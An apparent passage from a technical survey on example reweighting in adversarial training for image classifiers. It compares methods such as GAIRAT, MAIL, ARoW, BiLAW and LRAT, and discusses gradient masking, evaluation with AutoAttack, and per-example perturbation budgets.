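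The measurements show that adversarial training is hard to fit, but not whether this is due to too little capacity or too little training time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that long enough training could also bring the error near zero. They argue that the region around each image is exponentially large, with a volume of (1 + ε)ᵈ for d inputs. This is unconvincing, since a box of side 2ε has a volume of (2ε)ᵈ, which shrinks towards zero as d grows when ε is small.

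Vulnerable examples already have larger losses, which gives them more influence on training. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which examples matter, because adversarial training teaches the model to prevent large losses under attack. To avoid this "blocking effect", they base the weights on a count of attack steps instead.

On CIFAR-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. The paper states that the method works better against some attacks than others, and in later tests with AutoAttack, it was less robust than ordinary adversarial training.

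### Margins, and attackers who choose their targets

The previous section's formula for the right trade-off assumed that attackers alter a random share of inputs. A real attacker may be able to choose. Someone with a hundred malicious files, for instance, could check which of them the classifier is least sure about and rework only those. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, train against such an attacker. Their signal is the margin on the attacked input, and their rule is

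w = exp(−α × margin),

where α sets how steeply the weight rises as the margin falls. With α = 2, the safe example has a weight of 0.20, the borderline one 0.82 and the fooled one 2.72.

The justification comes from importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution with samples from another. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs and D′ the distribution of inputs that the attacker chooses and alters. The defender wants a low average loss over D′ but has training examples only from D. Multiplying each example's loss by the ratio D′/D corrects for the difference:

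E over D′ of [ loss ] = E over D of [ (D′/D) · loss ].

An example the attacker would pick three times as often as chance should thus get three times the weight. Zeng and colleagues do not know D′, so they assume that the ratio is exp(−α × margin). After rescaling, the weights of the three examples are 5%, 22% and 73%, which are the attacker's probabilities of choosing each one. The rule and α stay fixed during training, so the weights, which Zeng and colleagues call "learnable", change only because the model's margins do.

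The whole argument depends on the assumption about D′, and importance weights do not automatically favour hard examples. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), the weights are proportional to exp(−c × loss) times a "volume" term, the average of exp(c × loss) over the region around the input. The volume term requires too much computation, but without it hard examples get weights near zero. With c = 10, for example, the safe example would get several hundred thousand times the weight of the fooled one. The method avoids this by replacing c in the weights with a tiny constant such as 0.001, which makes all the weights almost equal.

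### How this differs from distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is an older approach to the same worry that future inputs may follow a different distribution from the training data. It minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a set distance ρ of the training data:

min over θ of max over D′ within ρ of D of E over D′ of [ loss ].

Here D′ is found by solving an optimisation problem, and ρ limits how far the attacker can move from the original mix of inputs. Zeng and colleagues fix the form of D′ in advance and set no such limit, because an attacker who can change each image only slightly may be free to choose which images to attack. Their rule also takes less computation. DRO, as they describe it, needs the loss of every training example before each update, while their weights need only the margins in the current batch.

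Zeng and colleagues also test models with DRO, limiting the squared distance between the attacker's probabilities and equal ones. When that limit is small, the worst distribution raises or lowers each example's probability in proportion to how far its loss is above or below the average. For the three examples and ρ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 17%, 31% and 53%, much closer to equal than the exponential rule's 5%, 22% and 73%. In this test on CIFAR-10, the model trained with exponential weights had a lower loss than the unweighted one at every value of ρ they tried.

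### Testing against an attacker who prefers vulnerable inputs

For their main test on CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues attacked every test image with PGD and then gave each image a probability proportional to exp(−α × margin). Their measure is the sum of these probabilities over the images the model still classifies correctly. This sum is already a weighted mean, so the 2020 preprint's formula is wrong because it divides by the number of images again. The version published in 2021 omits the extra division.

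In the three-example case, the model is right on the safe and borderline examples, so ordinary robust accuracy is 67%. The weighted figure is only 27%, since the attacker chooses the fooled example 73% of the time. The results with α = 2 show a similar drop:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, random targets | Robust accuracy, vulnerable targets preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.93% | 53.38% | 19.78% |
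| TRADES with example weights | 83.41% | 54.10% | 23.62% |

The weights raised robust accuracy against the selective attacker by 3.8 points without lowering clean accuracy. Both models still fail on more than three quarters of that attacker's attempts. The usual robust accuracy therefore greatly overstates how well either model would resist attackers who can choose their targets.

The 3.8-point gain is less certain than the drop. Zeng and colleagues used the same exponential rule, with the same α, to train the model and to define the attacker, which favours their method. Weighted accuracy also depends on the model's confidence, so a less confident model can score better without resisting more attacks. If all three margins in the example were half as large, the model would give the same answers, but its weighted accuracy would rise from 27% to 45%.

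Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in the preprint's appendix, where they replaced the cross-entropy inside PGD with a loss built from the margin. Against a milder selective attacker, with α = 1, the weighted model led TRADES by 36.36% to 33.36% under the usual PGD. Under the margin-based attack it led by only 25.70% to 25.64%, and it did slightly worse than TRADES against random targets. With plain adversarial training in place of TRADES, weighting still gave a gain of about one point.

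### MAIL: a smooth signal and an adjustable rule

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, also use margins, partly because they found two faults in GAIRAT's step count, κ. One is that κ depends on the path the attack takes. In their example, ordinary PGD failed to get an image misclassified in 50 steps, so GAIRAT would treat the image as perfectly safe, but a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded after about 15.

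The other fault is that κ takes only a few values, and the highest one covers both very safe examples and examples that barely survive the attack. In the linear model from the first section, with a step of 0.1 and ε = 0.27, each full step lowers the score by 0.3, and the budget limits the total reduction to 0.81. An input with a score of 0.80 ends at −0.01 on the third step, so κ = 3 and its GAIRAT weight is 0.98. An input with a score of 0.82 ends at 0.01 and PGD never succeeds, so κ = 10 and its weight is 0.00005. Yet the two inputs are almost equally vulnerable, with margins under attack of −0.005 and 0.005.

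The method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), can take its margin from the attacked input or the clean one. A third signal is the drop in the correct class's probability between the clean input and the point where the attack succeeds. The margin on the attacked input did slightly better than the clean margin under most attacks, and Wang, Liu and colleagues adopted it. The rule is

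w = sigmoid(−γ(margin − b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Before rescaling, the weight is one half when the margin equals the threshold b, and γ sets how sharply the weight changes there. Unlike Zeng's exponential weight, it cannot exceed 1 at this stage. MAIL then rescales the weights to average 1. All weights stay at 1 for the first 74 of 100 epochs, until the first cut in the learning rate.

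The settings depend on the loss that MAIL modifies. The paper uses γ = 10 and b = −0.5 for plain adversarial training. For TRADES, it uses γ = 2 and b = 0 and applies the weight only to the divergence term. The table gives each example's share of the total weight if the batch contained only these three examples.

| Rule | Safe (margin 0.8) | Borderline (0.1) | Fooled (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
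| DRO, ρ = 0.1 | 16.6% | 30.5% | 52.8% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 12.5% | 33.4% | 54.2% |
| Zeng's rule, α = 2 | 5.4% | 21.9% | 72.7% |
| MAIL with plain adversarial training | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

MAIL with plain adversarial training, the steepest rule in the table, did not help against strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.22%, compared with 44.90% without the weights. The gentler version with TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.10% to 50.60% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.00% to 81.84%. On a larger network, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by only half a point and again lowered clean accuracy by more than two points.

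### ARoW: a weight derived from a bound

The rules so far are heuristics, or depend on a guess about the attacker. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving adversarial robustness by putting more regularizations on less robust samples*, derive a weight from an upper bound on the adversarial risk. Let z(x) be a permitted alteration of x that changes the model's answer, if one exists. They prove that

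R_rob ≤ R_nat + P( the answers at x and z(x) differ, and p_y(z(x)) < 1/2 ).

When an input adds to the boundary error, the model misclassifies z(x). The correct class is no longer the most probable one, so its probability is below one half. With two classes, the bound is exact.

To get a loss that they can train on, Yang and colleagues replace the change of answer with the TRADES divergence and the condition p < 1/2 with 2(1 − p), which is never smaller than the condition's value of 0 or 1. Their method, ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularization), minimises

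cross-entropy(f(x), y) + 2λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − p_y(x′)).

The cross-entropy uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over the other classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence is not an upper bound on the share of changed answers, so the final loss no longer bounds the adversarial risk.

The weight resembles MART's but uses the model's confidence on the attacked input instead of the clean one. For the three examples it is proportional to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.75, which gives shares of 8%, 35% and 58%, close to those of MAIL with TRADES. The difference from MART matters for the theory because an input that the model misclassifies without an attack cannot add to the boundary error, yet MART gives such inputs its largest weights. Yang and colleagues derived another bound that leads to the opposite rule from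 MART's, in which weights rise with confidence on the clean input, and the resulting method beat MART by a wide margin. But MART's first term also differs from that of these bound-based losses, so the result does not prove that weights should rise with clean confidence rather than fall.

On CIFAR-10 with a large network, ARoW reached 87.65% accuracy on clean images and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. Part of the difference comes from label smoothing. When both methods use it, ARoW leads by 1.3 points on clean images and half a point under AutoAttack.

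The gains also appear where the weights should produce them. Yang and colleagues grouped the test images by the probability that an ordinary adversarially trained model gives the correct class under attack, and counted how many images in each group survived a ten-step PGD attack:

| Probability of correct class under attack | Survive with TRADES | Survive with ARoW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 | +12.6% |
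| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 | +6.7% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 | +6.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 | +0.1% |

### Learning the weights

A fixed rule gives the same weight to all examples with the same margin. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, instead train a small second network to produce the weights. This network takes one margin for each class as input, because an attack often pushes an image into a class other than the model's second choice. They find that this happens more often in robust networks than in ordinary ones.

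The method, BiLAW, relies on bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The classifier minimises its weighted adversarial loss on the training images, while the weighting network tries to make the classifier robust on 1,000 images held out from training. Solving the inner problem fully before every update would be far too slow, so each round approximates it:

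1. Take a trial step with the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's adversarial loss on held-out images, and adjust the weighting network to reduce it.
3. Return to the classifier as it was before the trial step, compute new weights, and take the real step.

The second step raises an example's weight when its gradient points in a similar direction to the average gradient on the held-out images. Suppose the held-out gradient is (1, 0). A training example with gradient (2, 1) gains weight because the dot product of the two gradients is 2. An example with gradient (−1, 3) loses weight because its dot product is −1, even though its gradient is larger. A high-risk example therefore gains weight only if learning from it also helps on the held-out images.

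In practice, hard images still received higher learned weights. Low weights mostly went to centred objects on plain backgrounds, and high weights to animals in odd poses and objects that even people would struggle to identify. Combined with TRADES on a large network, BiLAW raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.1% to 87.1%, and AutoAttack accuracy from 52.1% to 53.6%. The gain in clean accuracy is better supported, because Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 images, which gives each AutoAttack figure a standard error of about 1.6 points.

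An attacker who knows about the weights could try to exploit them by adding the weighting network to the attack's objective. In tests, this made the attack slightly less effective, because only the classifier's predictions matter once training is over.

### Do the hardest examples deserve more weight?

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the assumption behind all the fixed rules, that training benefits from extra attention to the examples the model finds hardest. Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the model misclassified them during training, then tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, robust accuracy on the hardest images began to rise. Robust accuracy on the test images began to fall at the same time, while accuracy on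 the easiest training images stayed the same. Lee and colleagues infer that the network fits hard images under attack only by memorising their labels, which does not help on new images. Removing hard images from training after epoch 100 raised robust accuracy.

They also argue that attacks widen the gap between easy and hard examples. Suppose an attack on a two-class linear model lowers every score by 0.9. For an input with a score of 4, the gradient factor 1 − p rises from 0.018 to 0.043. For an input with a score of 0.8, it rises from 0.31 to 0.52, an increase almost nine times as large. A rule that gives extra weight to low-margin examples would widen the gap further.

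GAIRAT's creators had given the opposite explanation for this fall in test robustness, known as robust overfitting. They argued that the many safe examples outweigh the few vulnerable ones late in training. As evidence, they reported that GAIRAT reduced robust overfitting, but they measured this with PGD, which greatly overstates GAIRAT's robustness. Lee and colleagues' evidence is more direct because it shows which training images the network was still learning when test robustness fell.

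The MART experiment does not necessarily contradict them, even though robust accuracy dropped sharply when the misclassified images were not attacked. Those images stayed in the training set, so the network could still fit their labels with features that an attacker can easily change. When the images are removed, training no longer pushes the network to use such features to fit them.

Lee and colleagues use label smoothing in proportion to an image's difficulty. They do not recommend discarding hard images, because the right cut-off is difficult to find. The smoothing is meant to make the network less likely to memorise a hard image's label, which suggests that it matters which part of the loss the weight multiplies. GAIRAT, Zeng's rule with plain adversarial training, and the plain version of MAIL put more weight on predicting the given label under attack, which encourages memorisation if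 the image is misleading or its label is wrong. MART, ARoW and MAIL with TRADES weight the divergence, which does not use the label. MAIL's AutoAttack results fit this explanation, since its weights helped when applied to the divergence but not when applied to the label loss. BiLAW is a partial exception because it improved on plain adversarial training under AutoAttack even with its weights on the label loss, but those weights depend on whether an example helps on held-out images.

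## Do the weighted models resist attacks they were not trained on?

Most weighting methods look best under PGD, the attack they train on. GAIRAT gained almost six points under PGD but fell behind plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, so PGD must have missed adversarial examples that other attacks could find.

### Gradient masking and adapted attacks

Under gradient masking, PGD fails because the gradients mislead it, but an attacker who searches in another way can still succeed. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of such misleading gradients, as *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) recounts. Each has its own remedy:

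- Part of the model, such as a rounding step, has no useful derivative. The attacker replaces that part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- The model adds randomness, so a single gradient is mostly noise. The attacker averages over many random draws.
- A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the input in terms of other variables.

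An attacker who knows the defence will choose an attack suited to it, so a fair test must include such attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which asks for attacks adapted to the defence, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack provides a varied set of attacks but does not adapt them to the defence.

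Two results can also indicate gradient masking. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a black-box attack that does better suggests that the white-box attack's gradients are misleading. An attack that can change the input without any effective limit should reduce accuracy to zero, so any remaining accuracy also suggests masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applied this second check to models that read marks on ballots. With ε = 255/255, the attacker may replace the whole image, yet one model still had 16% accuracy under an iterative attack.

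The weakness of one-step training can appear suddenly as the perturbation budget ε grows. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a large network trained this way had 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. At ε = 8/255, it had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### The logit-scaling test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) adapted PGD to GAIRAT by multiplying the model's logits by a constant α before computing the loss that guides the attack. This scaling changes the attack but not the model's answers.

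Hitaj and colleagues tried values of α from 0.01 to 100. GAIRAT did worst at α = 10, where its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.89%, compared with the 53.76% that its creators had reported under ordinary PGD (α = 1) at the end of training. Plain adversarial training did worst under ordinary PGD, with 46.73% accuracy. Raising α to 10 weakened the attack on it, and accuracy rose to 52.61%. When each model is tested at its own worst value of α, GAIRAT is 2.8 points less robust than plain adversarial training.

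Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so making every entry larger changes nothing. Scaling the logits by α also changes the gradient's direction. The cross-entropy attack pushes up the logits of all the wrong classes at once, weighting each class in proportion to exp(α × logit). Suppose the strongest wrong class has a logit of 1.0 and the other eight have 0.5. At α = 1, the strongest gets only 17% of the weight. At α = 10, it gets 95%, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the correct one.

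Example weights could make a model unusually vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps rewarding a wider gap between the correct logit and the others, even on images the model already classifies correctly under attack. GAIRAT removes nearly all of that reward once an image withstands ten steps of PGD. Training then does little to widen the gap further, so an attack that uses the same budget more efficiently may succeed. This explanation fits the results, but Hitaj and colleagues did not test it directly.

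Running PGD for more steps did not expose the problem. GAIRAT's creators had run it with between 10 and 100 steps and concluded that it had converged, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely lowered the accuracy. An attack can converge and still overestimate robustness if it maximizes a poor objective.

### GAIRAT under other attacks

Hitaj and colleagues had not yet run AutoAttack. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, did so, and they added the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner. In their version, C&W takes the same kind of steps as PGD but raises the gap between the strongest wrong logit and the correct one. Logit scaling with a large α pushes in nearly the same direction. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, they found:

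| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT, their own method | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

GAIRAT led by 5 points under PGD but trailed by 16 under AutoAttack. On photographs of house numbers, it again led under PGD but trailed under AutoAttack, 38.74% to 47.84%. Gao and colleagues also tested a larger network on CIFAR-10, but GAIRAT's C&W and AutoAttack results there are identical, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

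Adding GAIRAT's weights to TRADES had a similar effect, lowering AutoAttack accuracy from 48.15% to 35.29% while raising PGD accuracy from 53.26% to 60.90%. This version weights the clean cross-entropy but not the divergence, so it too weights the part of the loss that uses the label.

Gao and colleagues blame differences in which images are vulnerable to each attack. About four fifths of the training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2, which is reasonable only if those images are safe under every attack. But the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W.

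Part of this difference comes from how they measured vulnerability. They used the probability of the correct class for PGD and the margin for C&W. One image might have a probability of 0.40 for the correct class and 0.38 for the strongest wrong one, while another has 0.30 for the correct class and the rest spread evenly over nine others. The second looks more vulnerable by probability, but the first looks more vulnerable by margin, because its margin is 0.02 and the second's is about 0.22. The two measures can therefore rank the same attacked images differently.

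### Is the choice of training attack to blame?

The revised version of *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* concedes that GAIRAT "cannot perform equally well on all existing attacks" and argues that training on one attack cannot protect against all of them. That is true, but plain adversarial training also uses only PGD, and in a test by Gao and colleagues, its accuracy was 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while GAIRAT's was 23.7 points lower. They also trained GAIRAT on C&W examples, and its accuracy under C&W still dropped.

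Gao and colleagues' method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each training image with both PGD and C&W. It weights each attack's loss by 2√(1 − V), where V is the correct class's probability for PGD and the margin for C&W. If the two weights add up to less than 0.1, a loss on the clean image gets the difference, so every image keeps some influence on training.

LRAT gives some images more total weight than others, but the differences are small. The safe, borderline and fooled examples from the previous section would get 17%, 36% and 47% of the weight if both attacks produced the same outputs. By contrast, GAIRAT gives an image that PGD cannot make the model misclassify about 1/20,000 of the weight of a misclassified one.

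LRAT reached 48.60% under AutoAttack, essentially the same as the 48.57% of plain adversarial training. Adding LRAT to TRADES changed the result by less than a tenth of a point on both network sizes. On images of house numbers, LRAT did slightly worse than plain adversarial training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is minor.

In an ablation with PGD as the only training attack and no floor on the weights, the gentler rule still reached 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack. So neither weighting examples nor training only on PGD is enough to cause GAIRAT's collapse. Its extremely unequal weights are the more likely cause.

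The floor probably matters little. Without it, accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.80%, or 0.8 points lower, but the difference may be variation between training runs. As written, the formula applies the floor only when the model gives the correct class a probability above 99.9% under both attacks, which should be rare for a model that gets only half of attacked images right.

The GAIRAT paper also reports a version that does well under AutoAttack. It uses 500,000 extra images and reaches 59.64% accuracy, compared with 59.53% for the earlier method it builds on. This version gives an image's PGD example a weight of ω and its C&W example a weight of 1 − ω, so every image has the same total weight. The only version with a good AutoAttack result therefore doesn't give vulnerable images more weight than others.

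### Weight collapse

Another drawback of very unequal weights is that only a few examples shape the model. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of examples when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single example dominates. For the three hypothetical examples, the effective sample size is 2.6 with LRAT's weights and 2.4 with MAIL with TRADES. It is 1.01 with the steep version of MAIL for plain adversarial training, so almost all of the training signal comes from the fooled example.

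*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* describes the opposite failure, "catastrophic weight collapse", in which the easiest examples get almost all the weight. This happens when training uses the paper's exp(−c × loss) weights without the volume term and c is large. With c = 10, the effective sample size is again 1.01, but the safe example dominates.

The danger depends heavily on c. The method sets c to 0.001 in the weights, so the safe example counts just 0.13% more than the fooled one. The experiments used c = 0.42 to generate attacks. If the weights used that value too, the safe example would count only 1.7 times as much as the fooled one, but an example with a loss of 10 would get just 1.5% of the weight of an example with no loss.

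Weights this close to equal are unlikely to have much effect. With them added to PGD training, accuracy under C&W rose by 0.9 points in one of four combinations of network and dataset and fell by up to 1.6 points in the other three. The method is meant mainly to improve resistance to random changes, and those results were also mixed on CIFAR-10 but consistently better on CIFAR-100. Differences of this size may largely reflect chance variation between runs.

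### TRADES can overstate robustness too

TRADES does not weight examples, but many weighting methods build on it or use it as a baseline. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that it sometimes produces gradient masking even without weighting. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 several times with the same settings and different random seeds. A normal run had 24.41% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack. An unstable run had higher accuracy under PGD, 28.72%, but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, alone reduced the unstable run's accuracy to 12.15%.

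A run counted as unstable when its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows how many of ten runs were unstable on CIFAR-100 at a learning rate of 0.1.

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower learning rates also helped. At β = 3 with batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. When Li and colleagues cut the rate during training, as is usual, the instability disappeared at β = 3 but remained in all three runs at β = 1, where AutoAttack accuracy averaged 4.82%. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at β = 1, and none were at 3 or 6. Most CIFAR-10 comparisons with TRADES at its usual β of 6 are therefore probably safe. Developers who try several values of β have more reason for care, because PGD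 is most likely to overstate the robustness of models trained with the lowest values.

The likely cause is the divergence term. A network can reduce the divergence that the attack finds by becoming stable, or by making its loss surface too rugged for the attack to search effectively. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests that it had adapted to the attack. Adversarial logit pairing, which also pulls the outputs on clean and attacked images together, had a similar problem. Li and colleagues note that researchers abandoned it after several analyses found that it overstated robustness.

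They detect the problem with a score called FOSC (first-order stationary condition), which estimates how much further an attack could still raise the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget it is

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩,

where δ is the change the attack found, g is the gradient at that point, and ⟨δ, g⟩ is their dot product. In the linear example from the first section with ε = 0.3, the score is 0.28 at the clean input and zero at the worst one, where the attack has nothing left to gain. In a masked network the score is high even after the attack has finished.

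Some unstable runs recovered without help. Their clean training accuracy dipped slightly in the same epoch that FOSC fell to nearly zero, as if one large update had moved the network out of the rugged region. Li and colleagues imitate this recovery by adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches after an epoch with high FOSC. With the noise, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99% on the same seeds, which is close to the accuracy of normal runs.

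### Which gains survive

*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) re-tested MART and MAIL on CIFAR-10 with a large network. SPSA, in the last column, is a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.23% | 56.32% | 51.92% | 61.05% |
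| TRADES | 84.70% | 56.30% | 53.07% | 61.15% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.10% | 51.11% | 58.91% |
| MAIL | 86.81% | 60.49% | 47.11% | 59.25% |

The models rank in almost the opposite order under PGD as under AutoAttack. MAIL is the only one of the four that does worse under the black-box attack than under PGD, which is a sign of gradient masking. Its results resemble those of the plain version of MAIL, which multiplies the label loss by steep weights.

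On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of small photographs, MART still had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training (19.18% versus 17.91%), though its clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. MAIL scored below both under AutoAttack, at 17.42%.

MART's results in 2026 papers are also mixed. In the C&W tests of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* on CIFAR-10, MART beat plain adversarial training 47.02% to 44.94% on an 18-layer network but lost 42.29% to 44.33% on a larger one. The same reversal occurred on CIFAR-100. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that MART's accuracy drops sharply as the number of attack steps rises from 10 to 500.

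Steep weights also reduce robustness when a small network learns from a robust larger one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) gives each example its own weight in this setting. Mild weighting slightly improved clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, while steep weighting substantially lowered accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack.

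The gains that hold up under AutoAttack are small and come from gentler or learned weights. ARoW, BiLAW and MAIL with TRADES beat TRADES by about 0.5 to 2.5 points. The largest of these gains took MAIL with TRADES to 50.60% accuracy on an 18-layer network, but *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reaches 50.45% on a network of that size with a fast method that doesn't weight examples. In the fast method's models, the full AutoAttack suite found no weaknesses that the suite's gradient-based attacks had missed, so gradient masking is unlikely.

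*Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization* proposes a method that favours the opposite examples from GAIRAT. It adds a term that rewards a wide gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the others, but only on attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Of the three hypothetical examples, the term would apply to the safe and borderline ones but not to the fooled one. Adding it to plain adversarial training raised the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 0.46 points under PGD and by 1.65 under AutoAttack. The larger gain under the stronger test suggests that safe examples are still useful for training, and that GAIRAT loses real robustness by ignoring them.

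## What else can be weighted besides each example's loss?

Example weights set how much each attacked image counts in the loss, but they don't change the attack. Every image gets the same budget, every pixel gets the same ε, and the training program attacks the whole batch. A training method can vary any of these, and it can also weight whole classes.

### A budget for each example

A fixed ε creates conflicting requirements where two classes lie close together. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with birds above 0 and deer below 0. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move a bird at 0.05 anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. In adversarial training, the classifier must answer "bird" over that whole range, although the part below 0 belongs to deer. For a deer at −0.05, it must answer "deer" from −0.15 to 0.05. No classifier can do both between −0.05 and 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the two ranges would only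 touch at 0.

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 bird whose permitted region at ε = 8/255 contains images that look like deer. This conflicts with the usual view that 8/255 is too small to change the correct label. The paper's evidence is a selection of pictures, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Their method, IAAT, stores a separate budget εᵢ for each training image and updates it every epoch:

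1. Run PGD with a slightly larger budget, εᵢ + γ. If the model still answers correctly, adopt the larger budget.
2. Otherwise, run PGD with εᵢ. If the model answers correctly, keep εᵢ.
3. Otherwise, reduce the budget to εᵢ − γ.

The program then averages the result with the old value so that budgets change gradually. Training usually starts with about ten epochs at a uniform ε, because an untrained network fails on almost everything and the budgets would shrink toward zero. The rule depends on the model's decision boundary, which may differ from the true one, so an image can get a small budget because it is ambiguous or because the model handles it poorly. However, Balaji and colleagues report that many images with small budgets do look ambiguous to people.

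On ImageNet, they compared IAAT with training at a fixed 16/255, using a 50-layer network and attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Training | Clean | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| IAAT | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

Compared with a model trained at a fixed perturbation budget, IAAT is more accurate on clean images and against weak attacks, but much less accurate against attacks at that budget. On CIFAR-10, with a large network, IAAT raised clean accuracy from 86.85% to 91.34% and PGD accuracy from 44.84% to 46.54%, but accuracy under attacks transferred from another model fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. The PGD gain is uncertain because the paper predates AutoAttack.

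*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) works directly with each input's distance to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change that makes the answer wrong. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial, where "margin" means this distance rather than a difference in probabilities. In the linear example from the first section, MMA would train on the input moved by about 0.27, to (0.23, 0.47), where the score is zero.

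For a deep network, MMA runs PGD and then searches along the line from the clean image to the attacked one for the point where the network's prediction changes. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the decision boundary away from the clean image. Once an image's distance to the boundary exceeds a threshold d_max, MMA stops attacking it.

Ding and colleagues prove that training with a fixed ε can fail to move the decision boundary away from an image. If the boundary is 3 levels from the image and the attack uses 8, an update may reduce the loss at 8 but move the boundary closer, from 3 to 2. They tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images under an ℓ2 budget. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were still less than 0.05 from the boundary with a fixed ε, compared with 20.4% under MMA.

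MMA is also less sensitive to its settings than training with a fixed ε. Fixed-ε training at 24/255 reached 10.90% clean accuracy, which is about chance for ten classes. With d_max at 32/255, MMA reached 84.36% on clean images and 47.18% under attack at 8/255. TRADES was better on both measures, at 84.92% and 52.92%.

Neither method attacks images that the model already misclassifies. In the MART experiment, leaving such images unattacked sharply lowered robust accuracy, which may help explain why MMA did worse than plain adversarial training in a later test by Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*. On a large CIFAR-10 network, MMA reached 44.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.92% for plain adversarial training.

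Their own method attacks every image and sets the budget with a formula:

εᵢ = ε · exp(α × margin),

where the margin is the usual difference in probabilities, on the clean input. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.58, an image with a margin of 0.8 gets a budget of 12.7/255. A margin of 0.1 gives 8.5/255, and a margin of −0.5 gives 6.0/255. Safe images thus face stronger attacks, whereas most example weights favour vulnerable images.

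The reasoning is that the same attack budget affects an easy example less than a hard one, so attacking the easy example with a larger budget is more informative.

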